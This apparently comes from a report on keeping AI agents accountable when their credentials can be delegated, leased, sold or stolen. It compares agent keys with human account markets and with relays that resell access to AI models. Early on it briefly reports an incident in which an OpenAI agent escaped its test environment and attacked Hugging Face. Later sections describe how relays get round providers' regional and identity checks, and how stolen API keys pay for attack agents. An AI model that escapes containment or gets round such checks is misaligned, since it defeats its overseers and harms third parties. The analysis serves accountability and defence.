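# Keeping accountability attached to AI agents when credentials can be delegated or sold

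## What accountability for an agent requires, and how credentials change hands

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making purchases, posting online or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides each pass through the loop into planning a step, acting with the available tools and observing the result. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who ought to answer for the agent's actions.

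An agent gets into a bank, a shop or a server by presenting a credential, which here means anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, key, token or certificate. (NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word more narrowly in its *Glossary* of digital identity terms, to mean the record that binds an identity to the password or key its holder controls.) Credentials are mostly data, which people can copy. The person who registered a credential can give it to an agent, lend it, rent it out, sell it or lose it to a thief, and many systems will still treat whoever presents it as the person who registered it.

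The easiest credential to transfer is a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds a copy. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set the web standard for bearer tokens, which they define as tokens that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving control of a cryptographic key. Most API keys, the strings that programs send with their requests, work the same way, and many agents use them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, cites a count of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of these, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a system for issuing tokens with a limited scope and lifetime, and OAuth tokens are often bearer tokens too, usable by anyone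 with a copy until they expire.

### Three tests of accountability

People use "accountability" loosely, for anything from openness to good conduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines it more narrowly. An actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgement, and when it may face consequences. Bovens had in mind European officials answering to courts, parliaments and auditors. For an AI agent, the forum might be a regulator, a trading venue or a court hearing an injured customer's claim.

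Bovens could assume that the forum knows who the actor is. With agents, identifying the actor is often the hard part, so a definition by Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, has a more suitable starting point. It begins with establishing facts and assigning responsibility, then moves on to judging reasons and sanctioning. Together, the two accounts give three tests for any arrangement of agents and credentials, which are whether someone can trace the action to a principal, whether someone can make that principal explain it, and whether a sanction can reach the principal.

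Tracing comes first because the other two depend on it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call it "thin" identity, which means tying every AI action to some human principal. They compare it to the know-your-customer rules that connect bank transactions to identifiable people, and note that the identified human may turn out not to be liable. But a court cannot consider the question until it knows who that person is.

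An incident from 2026 shows how tracing can fail even when nobody is hiding. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the source became clear only when the two investigations came together. Chocron and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern, in which the service under attack can see the actions but not the account behind them, while the model's supplier has logs for every account but no quick way to find the right session. They grant that investigators can already solve single cases with platform records, financial trails and legal process,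 but they worry about the volume of cases.

The principal's name does not have to be public. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose an identifier that works like a licence plate. A passer-by learns little from it, but a registry can connect it to a legal person when something goes wrong.

The second test, explanation, requires more than a good log. Bovens holds that transparency alone does not amount to accountability, because publishing information obliges nobody to discuss it with anyone in particular. A log is also limited in what it can prove. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that the holder of a key signed something, which a digital signature can provide, from proof that a human understood and intended the particular action that followed. The second kind is an open problem that more cryptography will not solve. If Mara's agent buys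 the wrong shares, the signature shows that her agent's key was used, but somebody has to ask Mara what she understood and intended.

Scholars disagree on whether accountability requires sanctions. Bovens thinks it does, but that the possibility of a sanction is enough to distinguish being held to account from volunteering information. The sanction can be a fine, a ban or embarrassment, but it must fall on a person or a company. Reid and colleagues state that an AI cannot be sanctioned and cannot answer for its actions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that, in practice, a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed firm reopen under a new name to escape its debts.

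Arbel and colleagues would dispute part of this. They expect agents to make so many decisions without human review that sanctions on humans alone will deter too little. They want the law to act on AIs directly, through a new kind of company that AIs run and humans own. But their scheme also requires identifiable human owners, so even on their view the three tests are necessary for governing agents, though not sufficient.

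A principal may be easy to trace but impossible to sanction, for example because they have no assets or are in a country that ignores the forum's orders.

### The chain from a person to a logged action

In a hypothetical case, Mara wants software to trade for her. She passes the identity check that a trading service requires, and the service opens an account in her name. She registers a trading agent under the account with a $5,000 spending limit, and the service issues the agent a key. Dan wants to trade on the same service but cannot pass the check, so he offers Mara $150 a month to use her agent.

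Before Dan is involved, accountability depends on a chain of four links, each of which can fail in a different way: the real person, the verified account, the agent's credential and the logged action. An investigator works backwards, tracing a suspicious trade in the log to a key, the key to an account, and the account to Mara.

NIST defines identity proofing as collecting, validating and verifying information about someone until there is assurance that the claimed identity is real. It grades that assurance in levels, and no check is certain. An impostor can pass with forged documents or a faked video. A genuine person can also take the check on someone else's behalf, with no connection to the agent and no idea what it will do. In either case, the rest of the chain linking the agent to a person may work flawlessly and still lead to the wrong person.

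**The verified account.** After a single identity check, the service relies on authentication for the years the account remains in use. Under NIST's definition, authentication shows that someone possesses and controls the password, device or key bound to the account. The service infers that this person is Mara, which is justified only while she keeps those credentials to herself. If she hands over her login, the account stays "verified" even though someone else is using it.

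Control of an agent can pass to another party without anyone touching the account, while the agent's credential still appears valid. *AI Identity* (2026) describes such a case, in which the token is still correctly signed, the model's fingerprint still matches and every cryptographic check succeeds. Current identity systems cannot detect the transfer. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) similarly points out that authentication by key guarantees neither who is operating the agent nor what code is running, so a different program on Dan's computer could be using Mara's key. Ordinary poor administration can also break the link between a credential and whoever controls the agent. Reid and colleagues list agents that act through a service account shared among several principals, or attached to none, and agents that serve many users without any record of who asked for which task.

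**The logged action.** A complete log can still mislead. If Mara had given the agent her own password instead of registering the agent, every record would show Mara, and nobody reading the logs could tell the agent's actions from hers, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out. A log that relies on credentials can also record the wrong actor when a credential is misused. In an experiment in *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), some agents called a server with a session file from a neighbouring trial, and the audit log attributed their calls to that trial. According to the paper, most audit logs in commercial use have the same weakness.

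*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which examines a national identity layer for agents in China, treats tracing an action to an agent and tracing that agent to its principal as separate steps, each with its own evidence. An agent's signature on a message is strong evidence for the first step. However, it covers only what passes through the signing system, so investigators must rely on conventional evidence for harm done outside it.

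### Five ways control moves

Dan's offer is one of several ways someone other than Mara could come to direct the agent. The table lists five, assuming the service issued an ordinary bearer key.

| How control moves | Who consents | Who holds the secret | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Mara and the service | The agent has its own limited key; Mara keeps her login | Mara's agent, acting for Mara, which is true |
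| Theft | Neither Mara nor the service | The thief, and usually Mara as well | The same entry, now false |
| Sale | Mara and the buyer, but not the service | The buyer, for good, though Mara may have kept a copy | The same entry, now false |
| Lease | Mara and Dan, but not the service | Dan for the term, and Mara, who can cancel the key | The same entry, now false |
| A stranger's instructions | Mara and Dan, but not the service | Mara and her agent; Dan never has it | The same entry, true as far as it goes |

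The last column is nearly the same in every row, which is the difficulty. The rows differ in who knows the truth and whether they have any reason to tell it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes delegation as an arrangement in which the agent keeps its own identity and everyone understands that it is acting for somebody else. Under impersonation, the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from the person whose rights it is using. Mara stays accountable when she delegates, whatever the token's format, because the record can hold both her name and the agent's. In principle she could delegate to Dan just as openly, but the service would then see his name, and he has not passed its check.

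A thief steals a bearer key by copying it, so Mara's own copy still works and she may not notice the theft. Thieves have many opportunities. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP, and 2,117 of those were valid. After a theft, the trail leads to Mara, who cannot explain the trades, and a sanction would fall on her, the victim. The only advantage over the other cases is that Mara wants the truth to come out, so once she discovers the theft she has good reason to report it and have the service cancel the key.

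A seller has the opposite motive. If Mara sells the account, she and the buyer both gain if the service doesn't know about the sale, so neither will complain. An investigator still finds Mara, but she may be able to say little more than that she sold the account to a stranger, and losing an account she has already given up barely punishes her. The buyer also takes a risk, since he can't tell from a bearer key whether Mara has deleted her copy.

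Dan proposes a lease. Mara stays the registered holder, collects $1,800 a year and can end the arrangement by cancelling the key, while Dan spends up to the $5,000 limit under her name. If the regulator calls, Mara can explain why she rented the agent out but probably not why it made a particular trade. A sanction reaches her directly, but it reaches Dan only if she names him and "Dan" is his real name. Liability law determines who pays for any losses, and it may treat a careless victim quite differently from a willing landlord. In practice, a lease with no end date, to a tenant Mara never checks on, is much the same as a sale.

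The fifth way involves no transfer. Mara keeps the key, Dan tells her by message what to buy, and she passes the order to her agent. Every technical check passes, as it should, because the registered holder is using her own credential. The signature proves that her agent's key was used but gives no evidence of whose idea the trade was.

Whether accountability has failed here is debatable. An investigator can trace the trade to Mara, a regulator can make her explain it, and she will bear any fine, so by the three tests she is accountable for what Dan decided. But if the service introduced the identity check to keep people like Dan out of the market, the check has failed. The service can't simply forbid acting on other people's wishes, because anyone who takes a friend's tip does that. The system's designer has to decide whether it must establish who chose the trade, or only who will answer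 for it.

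## What the trade in human accounts shows

People were selling and renting out their accounts long before AI agents could use them. Researchers, journalists and prosecutors have described several of these markets in enough detail to show where the link between a person and a logged action is lost, who gets caught and who bears the losses. Some sellers create accounts that never had a real person behind them. Others pass an identity check honestly and then let a stranger use the account, as Mara would with Dan. This second group has proved harder to stop.

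### Accounts made in bulk

In 2012 Twitter allowed Thomas, McCoy and colleagues to buy fake accounts from merchants who were abusing its service. They followed 27 merchants for ten months and bought 121,027 accounts at a median price of four cents each (*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, 2013). Buyers in this market want to mount a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many by registering multiple identities. Merchants delivered 90% of orders within three days and rarely changed their prices, which Thomas and colleagues attributed to the weak pressure from Twitter's defences.

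Twitter's sign-up checks raised the merchants' costs. Twitter asked new users to confirm an email address and sometimes to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Accounts with a confirmed address sold for an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for accounts without one. When Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA, 92% of the merchants' attempts failed, but they kept trying and still registered thousands of accounts. Neither check established who the user was, so an investigator who traced a spam message to one of these accounts would find an invented name instead of the person responsible.

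Merchants typically held an account for a month before selling it because older accounts were more attractive to buyers, and one sold accounts that were nearly a year old. Twitter mainly looked for spamming, so it had little to detect in accounts that had never posted. It eventually suspended only 8% of the dormant accounts that researchers had bought. An account's quiet history is therefore weak evidence of how it will be used once it changes hands.

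Buyers also risked having their accounts resold. Thomas and colleagues deliberately left the passwords unchanged, and somebody else logged in to 10% of the accounts, typically within three days. About 6% then began posting or following people, a sign that the merchant had sold them a second time. One merchant tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times.

The researchers then used their purchases to train a classifier to detect signs of automation, such as patterns in the account names, sign-up steps that the merchants' software skipped, and forms filled in faster than a person could. The classifier flagged several million accounts from a year of registrations, and Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of all the accounts the 27 merchants had registered. The researchers immediately placed new orders with ten of the merchants, and 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received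 had already been suspended. "All of the stock got suspended," one merchant wrote, adding that it had happened to every seller.

Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and this time only 54% were already suspended on delivery. Prices had not risen noticeably. The purge had wiped out the merchants' stock but not their ability to make more accounts, and Thomas and colleagues concluded that Twitter would have to catch fake accounts at sign-up and make them more expensive to register. They also warned that their classifier was accurate because they applied it retrospectively, to accounts whose makers could no longer change anything.

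The 27 sellers lost their stock after earning between $127,000 and $459,000 from Twitter accounts in a year. Twitter's users bore most of the harm. In a typical month, the sellers supplied 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam.

In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and found that sellers were getting round phone verification by abusing free internet phone services on a large scale. A year earlier, phone verification had looked like a stronger barrier, because Facebook accounts tied to a phone number sold for $0.45 to $1.50, against $0.10 for those without one.

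The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index now tracks this market daily, recording what vendors charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account on each of more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives worldwide averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.12 for Amazon. The team's attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% with another. In 2013, Thomas and colleagues had seen phone verification advertised at $0.10 to $0.25. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that platforms have made phone verification harder to buy in twelve years.

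Countries have affected the price of verifying a fake account more than platforms have. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy one. Phone number rules, which social media companies don't control, therefore seem to raise the cost of a fake account up to fiftyfold.

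On most platforms, a spammer does not need a Japanese number to reach Japanese users. WhatsApp and Telegram are exceptions, because other users can see the country of the number. Prices on those two rose by 15% and 12% on average in the month before a national election, while the Cambridge team found no link between prices and elections on platforms like Facebook. Bans seem to shift the trade to other countries' numbers. Russia outlawed registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, but vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. In April 2025, the UK legislated against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply this market. The Cambridge team proposes using its index to test whether that law works.

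### Couriers who rent out their accounts

A strict identity check would keep out most of the accounts above, because there is no real person behind them to pass it. It would do much less to stop a real person from passing the check and then sharing the account.

British food couriers have rented out their accounts on a large scale. Riders for Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat are self-employed and may send a substitute, so lending an account was allowed. Until 2024 the companies left it to account holders to check that their substitutes were adults with the right to work in the UK, so the only person checking a borrower was the one charging them rent. A courier who also worked for a union told researchers that, in practice, nobody bothered to check.

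The Conversation's *I'm always delivering food while hungry* describes researchers' interviews with riders in one English city in 2021 and 2022, including seven undocumented migrants who rented accounts and three account holders who supplied them. The researchers say the sample is not representative. Adverts on social media typically asked for £55 to £100 a week. One account holder, whom the researchers call Sam, had charged £70 a week for three years and signed up friends and relatives to get more accounts to rent out. The renters kept between £900 and £1,500 a month after paying for the account and their gear, and often worked 80 to 115 hours a week. Even £1,500 a month for 80-hour weeks comes to about £4.30 an hour, when the minimum wage was £9.50.

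The account holder has a great deal of power over the renter because the platform pays the holder, who deducts the rent and passes on the rest. Renters told the researchers they lived with the threat of not being paid. For one of them, Mario, an account could stop working at any moment because the broker had found someone who would pay more. *From taxis to food delivery*, by PICUM, a network of groups that support undocumented migrants, describes holders who threaten to report renters who complain.

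In the worst cases, nobody answers for the outcome. Marketplace (2023) reported that a boy named Leo started delivering for Deliveroo at 15 by sharing an account, although riders must be 18. He died at 17 on a borrowed motorbike. "No one's accountable, not at all for anything," a relative said.

The identity check correctly confirmed that Sam is who he says he is and that he may legally work. The chain breaks between the verified account and whoever is holding the phone. The apps occasionally ask riders for a selfie, which is a good way to catch a thief, but this did not stop these rentals because the account holder took part willingly.

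The companies have since tightened their checks several times. In 2024, according to the Home Office, all three agreed to check for themselves that substitutes had the right to work. Deliveroo began registering substitutes and later told MPs, in a letter quoted in NotLtd's *Deliveroo sacks over 100 riders in crackdown on illegal workers*, that it had removed 105 riders since April 2024 because their substitutes' documents were invalid. These checks can only catch substitutes whom the account holder declares, so an account holder can avoid them by quietly lending out a login.

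A year later, accounts were still for rent. Avrupa Times' *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers* cites an investigation by the Sun newspaper, which found dozens of online forums where riders sublet accounts, some for as little as £40 a week. That is below the range in the earlier interviews. If the new checks had made accounts scarce, prices would probably have risen, although the two figures come from different kinds of research and £40 was the lowest price.

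After ministers called the companies in, the firms promised in June 2025 to increase facial checks, with Just Eat moving from monthly to daily, according to the Home Office's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*. Three weeks later, the Home Office said in *New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working* that the checks had removed thousands of people from the platforms, but acknowledged that abuse continued. It also announced that it would give the firms the locations of hotels housing asylum seekers so they could look for suspicious patterns. Researchers quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’* object that this entangles immigration enforcement with the algorithms that manage riders' work.

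It is hard to tell how much difference these measures have made. In November 2025, after the stronger checks, officers arrested 171 riders in seven days and detained 60 of them for removal from the country, according to Convenience Store, a trade magazine. Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) reports 635 arrests from 635 visits in the first half of 2026, across warehousing, distribution and delivery combined. Visits had risen by 147% in a year and arrests by 70%, so arrests per visit had fallen from about one and a half to one. That might mean fewer people were working illegally, or only that officers were checking more widely. Repeating the random checks of April 2023 would give a better measure. In those checks, the Home Office found that two in five of the riders it stopped were working illegally, according to AOL's *Why your takeaway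 delivery rider could be an illegal Channel migrant*.

The latest change, in force since 1 October 2026, extends British right-to-work rules to many businesses that use individual subcontractors. Penalties are up to £45,000 per illegal worker for a first breach and up to £60,000 for repeat breaches. A company can protect itself by carrying out the prescribed checks and keeping the evidence. *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the example of a delivery driver whose contract allows substitutes. If a substitute is found to be working illegally, the business may be liable unless it had proper controls, including a check before the substitute started. The extension applies only to working arrangements that began on or after 1 October 2026, so it is too early to judge.

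So far, renters have usually faced the harshest consequences. Officers arrest the person making the deliveries, while the account holder risks losing the account. Tan (2026), in *5 charged over offences involving illegal food delivery work*, reports that prosecutors in Singapore have gone further by charging five men, including two foreigners who allegedly worked through Singaporeans' accounts and others accused of helping.

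People rent accounts for reasons besides immigration rules. CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* (2026) found delivery drivers in California using rented or stolen accounts to avoid background checks. The trade is also not well hidden. When a researcher for Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* began typing "uber account" into Facebook's search bar, Facebook suggested "uber account for rent". The project counted 80 groups trading in driver and courier accounts.

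### American identities for North Korean workers

North Korean IT workers have earned money for their government by taking remote jobs at American companies under American identities. They need help from inside the US because employers ship laptops to new hires and expect them to be where the laptops are. Prosecutors call a home that hosts many of these laptops a laptop farm.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm for North Korean workers. Fortune (2025) describes how she received the laptops, filled out identity forms and installed software that let the workers connect from abroad. She charged them $176,850. A judge ordered her to repay that sum and forfeit another $284,000 that was due to go to the North Koreans.

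The case of Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang was larger, involving the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, jobs at more than 100 companies and over $5 million in revenue, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The two were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in prison (Washington Times, 2026) and must forfeit the $600,000 they received (Tom's Hardware, *Two US citizens get combined 16 years in prison*). The hosts therefore received at most about an eighth of the revenue, and they were the participants an American court could reach.

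These schemes combine a stolen identity with a willing host. The person named on the job application usually knew nothing about it, so accountability had already failed at the identity check. The host knew, and made the false identity believable by keeping a company laptop running in an American home. The identity and the hosting can also come from different suppliers. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities to workers who found jobs at 40 companies, and received 60 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

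Some Americans have lent their own names to workers overseas, including three whose sentences in a Georgia case the Justice Department (2026) announced in March. Most of the money went to the overseas workers. This arrangement is the hardest for an employer to detect during hiring, because a background check on a real, consenting American with a clean record will find nothing wrong.

Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince received 18 months each in separate cases for hosting laptops at home. The employers in these cases had paid wages to people they were not allowed to hire, and then had to pay for the clean-up. Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms* puts the combined wages at $1.2 million and the clean-up costs at more than $1.5 million. Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth laptop farm operators to go to prison in 2026. These convictions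 show that investigators can find hosts, who keep many computers at a physical address. They are weak evidence of whether new people are still becoming hosts, because sentencing comes years after the hosting begins.

### Bank accounts and iris registrations

Launderers need bank accounts in other people's names, and they get many of them from people who lend or sell their own. Banks call these people money mules. Some do not understand what they have agreed to, but others accept a fee for letting money pass through. The bank has usually identified its customer correctly, so the failure is the same as with the couriers. Banks have an advantage over delivery apps because they watch every transaction and can freeze suspicious ones, but the money has often moved on by then. The mule is easy to find and may lose access to banking or face prosecution, while the recruiter looks for another account.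 The victim of the original fraud bears the loss unless somebody reimburses it. Under British rules introduced in 2024, the bank that received the money must share the cost of reimbursing many victims, which gives it a reason to look for mules among its own customers.

World ID is a harder test, because its designers set out to stop anyone from holding two identities. It is a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a unique human without giving a name, and people obtain it by having their irises scanned. In 2023 a black market in World ID registrations appeared in China, supplied by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The scans were genuine and nobody had registered twice. For a small payment, sellers let the only registration the system would allow them go to a buyer's phone.

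World, the project behind the credential, later let people cancel an old registration by returning for a new scan, and added a face check on the phone. Cancellation helps sellers who regret the sale and makes buying riskier, as Twitter merchants did by reselling accounts. Neither measure does much when the seller is still happy with the sale.

### What the cases have in common

An identity check covers only the moment when it is done. Sam passed his once and then rented out the account for three years, and the Twitter merchants let their accounts age before selling them. The delivery companies responded by checking more often. Repeating a check helps only if the wrong person would fail it, and an account holder who has agreed to a rental can be available to pass each one.

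Most account security is designed for holders who share the service's interest in keeping other people out. When a service detects an unfamiliar login, it warns the account's owner. If the owner is renting out the account, they already know about the login and are making money from it. In the cases above, the useful evidence tended to come from sources the holder did not control. Researchers bought the goods, officers stopped riders in the street, and investigators found laptops in a house.

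Poor people bear much of the risk. With courier accounts, it falls on the renter, who works long hours for little pay and faces deportation. With World ID registrations, it fell on the seller. Their poverty makes penalties a weaker deterrent. A fine is little threat to someone with no savings, and a lifetime ban may deprive a poor seller of something valuable later without changing what they do today, when they need the money. A crackdown can also appear to succeed by punishing the people who had the fewest alternatives, while brokers replace them.

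### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

What one rider can earn with a courier account limits its rent. The renters in the English study kept roughly £210 to £350 a week, so a holder could not have charged much more than £70 without driving them away. The rent for an agent's credential could be far higher, because the agent works day and night and the price depends on what it can do. Sharing may also be harder to detect. A courier account that delivers food for 20 hours a day probably has more than one rider, but such hours are normal for an agent.

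The ability to copy credentials changes the market more. Mario lost his account when the broker rented it to someone else, because two riders could not easily share it. Mara could give copies of a bearer key to Dan and ten other people, and all of them could use it at once until they hit a spending or request limit. She could charge each of them very little and still do well. In this respect leased agents would resemble the Twitter accounts, which merchants sold more than once, except that each agent would be tied to a verified person. Resellers already share accounts for AI models among customers in a similar way.

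A key can also be sent in a text message, without handing over a device. The laptop farms needed a house, which investigators could search, and a courier has to appear at the customer's door, where their face may not match the photo in the app. Dan could be in any country, so officers would have no equivalent of stopping riders in the street. This probably shifts the risk towards the registered holder. In the courier trade, the renter gets arrested and the holder loses an account, but with agents, the holder, Mara, may be the only person an investigator can find.

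Facial checks are also much less useful for agents. A delivery company asks for a selfie to check that the person doing the work is the person it approved. With an agent, the approved person was never going to do the work. A selfie from Mara would confirm that she exists and is still willing to cooperate, but both would also be true if she were renting the agent out.

An agent's access is easier to limit than a courier's. A courier account either lets its user deliver food or it doesn't, but a service can give an agent a narrow task, a short lifetime and a small budget. Mara's $5,000 limit caps both the damage Dan can do in her name and the value of her key to him. If the limit were $50, he would have no reason to pay her $150 a month.

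## The trade in accounts and keys for AI models

Mara's trading agent probably needs two keys, one from the trading service and one from the company that supplies its language model. Each time the agent plans a step, its software sends text to the model company along with the key, and the company bills the account holder. A large market in this access to models already exists, so there is direct evidence of what happens when strangers share the credentials that agents run on. (AI companies price their models per token, which here means a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. It has nothing to do with the access tokens described earlier.)

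### Relays and their suppliers

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but many people there use them anyway. They often go through a relay, a service that sends strangers' requests through accounts registered to other people. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a trade that operates openly on shopping sites and messaging apps, with customers including professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. A customer points their software at the relay's server instead of Anthropic's and pays in yuan. The relay forwards each request through one of its pooled accounts and returns the answer.

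Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, with help from businesses that sell foreign phone numbers and payment cards. Relay operators sell access through these accounts and keep the service running when Anthropic closes some of them. Their customers include companies, app developers, and resellers who buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly. If Anthropic shuts down one relay, another can use the same merchants and serve the same customers. An investigator may also find that no single business knows both who registered an account and who used it.

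Relays usually charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic, and some charge as little as 5% of the official rate. Chinese developers explain these low prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that a relay profits from each customer in three ways.

Relays resell cheap access, which they get from the free credit that Anthropic gives new accounts, other people's unused allowances, and discounts meant for companies and universities. They also split a $200 monthly subscription among several customers, because heavy use costs far less under a flat fee than at the price per token. Some relays use accounts opened with stolen cards, but Qian could not establish how many. A single relay's pool may therefore contain leased, purchased and fraudulent accounts, and customers cannot know which account handled their request.

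Relays can also save money by delivering less than they promised. When a customer pays for Anthropic's best model, a relay may send the request to a cheaper one and relabel the answer. It may also charge for more tokens than the customer needed. Some of that waste is a side effect of how relays work. Suppliers discount text they have recently processed for the same account, and a customer loses the discount whenever the relay switches them to another account.

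The third source of profit, selling logs, is the least certain. A relay can keep a copy of everything that passes through it. A coding agent's logs are useful for training other models because they contain real engineering problems and the solutions people accepted. Several Chinese developers say relays make their actual profit from the logs and offer cheap tokens merely to attract customers. Qian reports this claim but says it remains unverified whether relays systematically collect and sell logs, or to whom. Datasets of Claude's outputs circulate publicly without a clear source, but they could have come from somewhere else.

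Qian also argues that relays need the income from logs to charge 10% or less. That seems doubtful, because free credits could explain similar prices for at least one service. In 2026, Okta, an identity software company, examined several resellers, including one called Poison Claude that charges 5–15% of the official price. Poison Claude tells customers that it pools accounts holding free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers. Its operators may have other, undisclosed income, but they could profit even at those prices if each account costs them almost nothing. The service was fairly small, with 881 users, 872 of them active, according to a page its operators had left exposed.

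Another reseller, Ecomagent, attributes its discounts to credits for start-ups, worth up to $100,000 from Anthropic and $350,000 from Google. Free trials attract the same kind of abuse. At one AI video company, Okta counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts, probably by bots, from 251 internet addresses.

Matt Lenhard found that these resellers mostly run one-api and new-api, two free programs that spread requests across a pool of credentials (summarised in Willison, 2026, *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*). Businesses also use these programs to manage their own keys, so the presence of the software doesn't show that anyone is reselling access.

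### Stolen keys

Some resellers steal the access they sell. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes break-ins in which criminals take over a company's access to AI models. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that Google saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations' bills reached $1 million before they cut off the thieves. The victims included banks, retailers, technology firms and transport companies.

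In this trade, one group breaks in and steals the keys, while another runs what Google calls an "LLM Mixer", a relay that pools stolen access and sells it to subscribers. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a mixer named Jet Night that offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night can only make a profit with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

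It would take about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to Jet Night to cover that one bill. A thief can profit by selling access for a tiny fraction of what it costs the victim, so a stolen key's resale price can greatly understate the damage. The problem would be smaller if suppliers let customers set a firm spending limit. Willison wants his own AI applications to stop working as soon as they reach a limit he has chosen, and says suppliers need to get much better at offering this.

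A company can be billed for an AI service it never used. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Google's cases, the thieves switched on AI models that the victim had not previously activated. Such a company would have had little reason to watch for unusual use of AI.

Victims want the theft to stop. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because companies discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Resellers understand the advantage of an account with no victim. One vendor whom Okta's researchers contacted charged $40 for an account created for the buyer, and claimed that a hacked account was more likely to get shut down. The offer was a fraud, and a criminal forum had already banned the vendor for cheating customers, but the sales pitch makes sense because an account opened for sale has no owner who wants it back.

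Criminals were already seeking access on a large scale before Google's report. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign with three connected participants, in which decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The campaign also targeted MCP servers, and someone who takes control of one may be able to use an agent's outside tools as well as its model.

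The worst outcome for accountability is that a stolen key makes its owner look like an attacker. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking agent that a seller advertised on a restricted criminal forum. The buyer supplies stolen keys, sets a budget and gives the agent a list of targets. The key's owner pays for the attacks, and the model supplier's records link the attacks to the owner's account. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which the security firm Bitsight could not verify.

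The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026. It attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models "or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency does not say how much resellers contribute, which matters for judging what stricter account checks could achieve, because an attacker who runs a downloaded open model on a rented server has no account with a model supplier. Bitsight found that criminals discussed such models much more often in 2026.

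### How the market answered each check

Anthropic has gone further than most AI companies in trying to establish who its customers are. The table lists its main controls and how the market has responded to them. The information on the market's responses comes mostly from Qian's account.

| Control | What it checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Regional blocks | Where a request comes from | Relays send requests from servers abroad |
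| Phone and card checks | Whether the user has a foreign phone number, a foreign card and a matching billing address | Specialist businesses sell phone numbers and payment cards |
| Ownership rule, September 2025 | Whether companies from an unsupported region own more than half of the customer | Relays continue to use accounts in other people's names |
| Photo ID and live selfie, April 2026 | Whether certain users match a government document | Suppliers offer forged documents or recruit real people to take the check |

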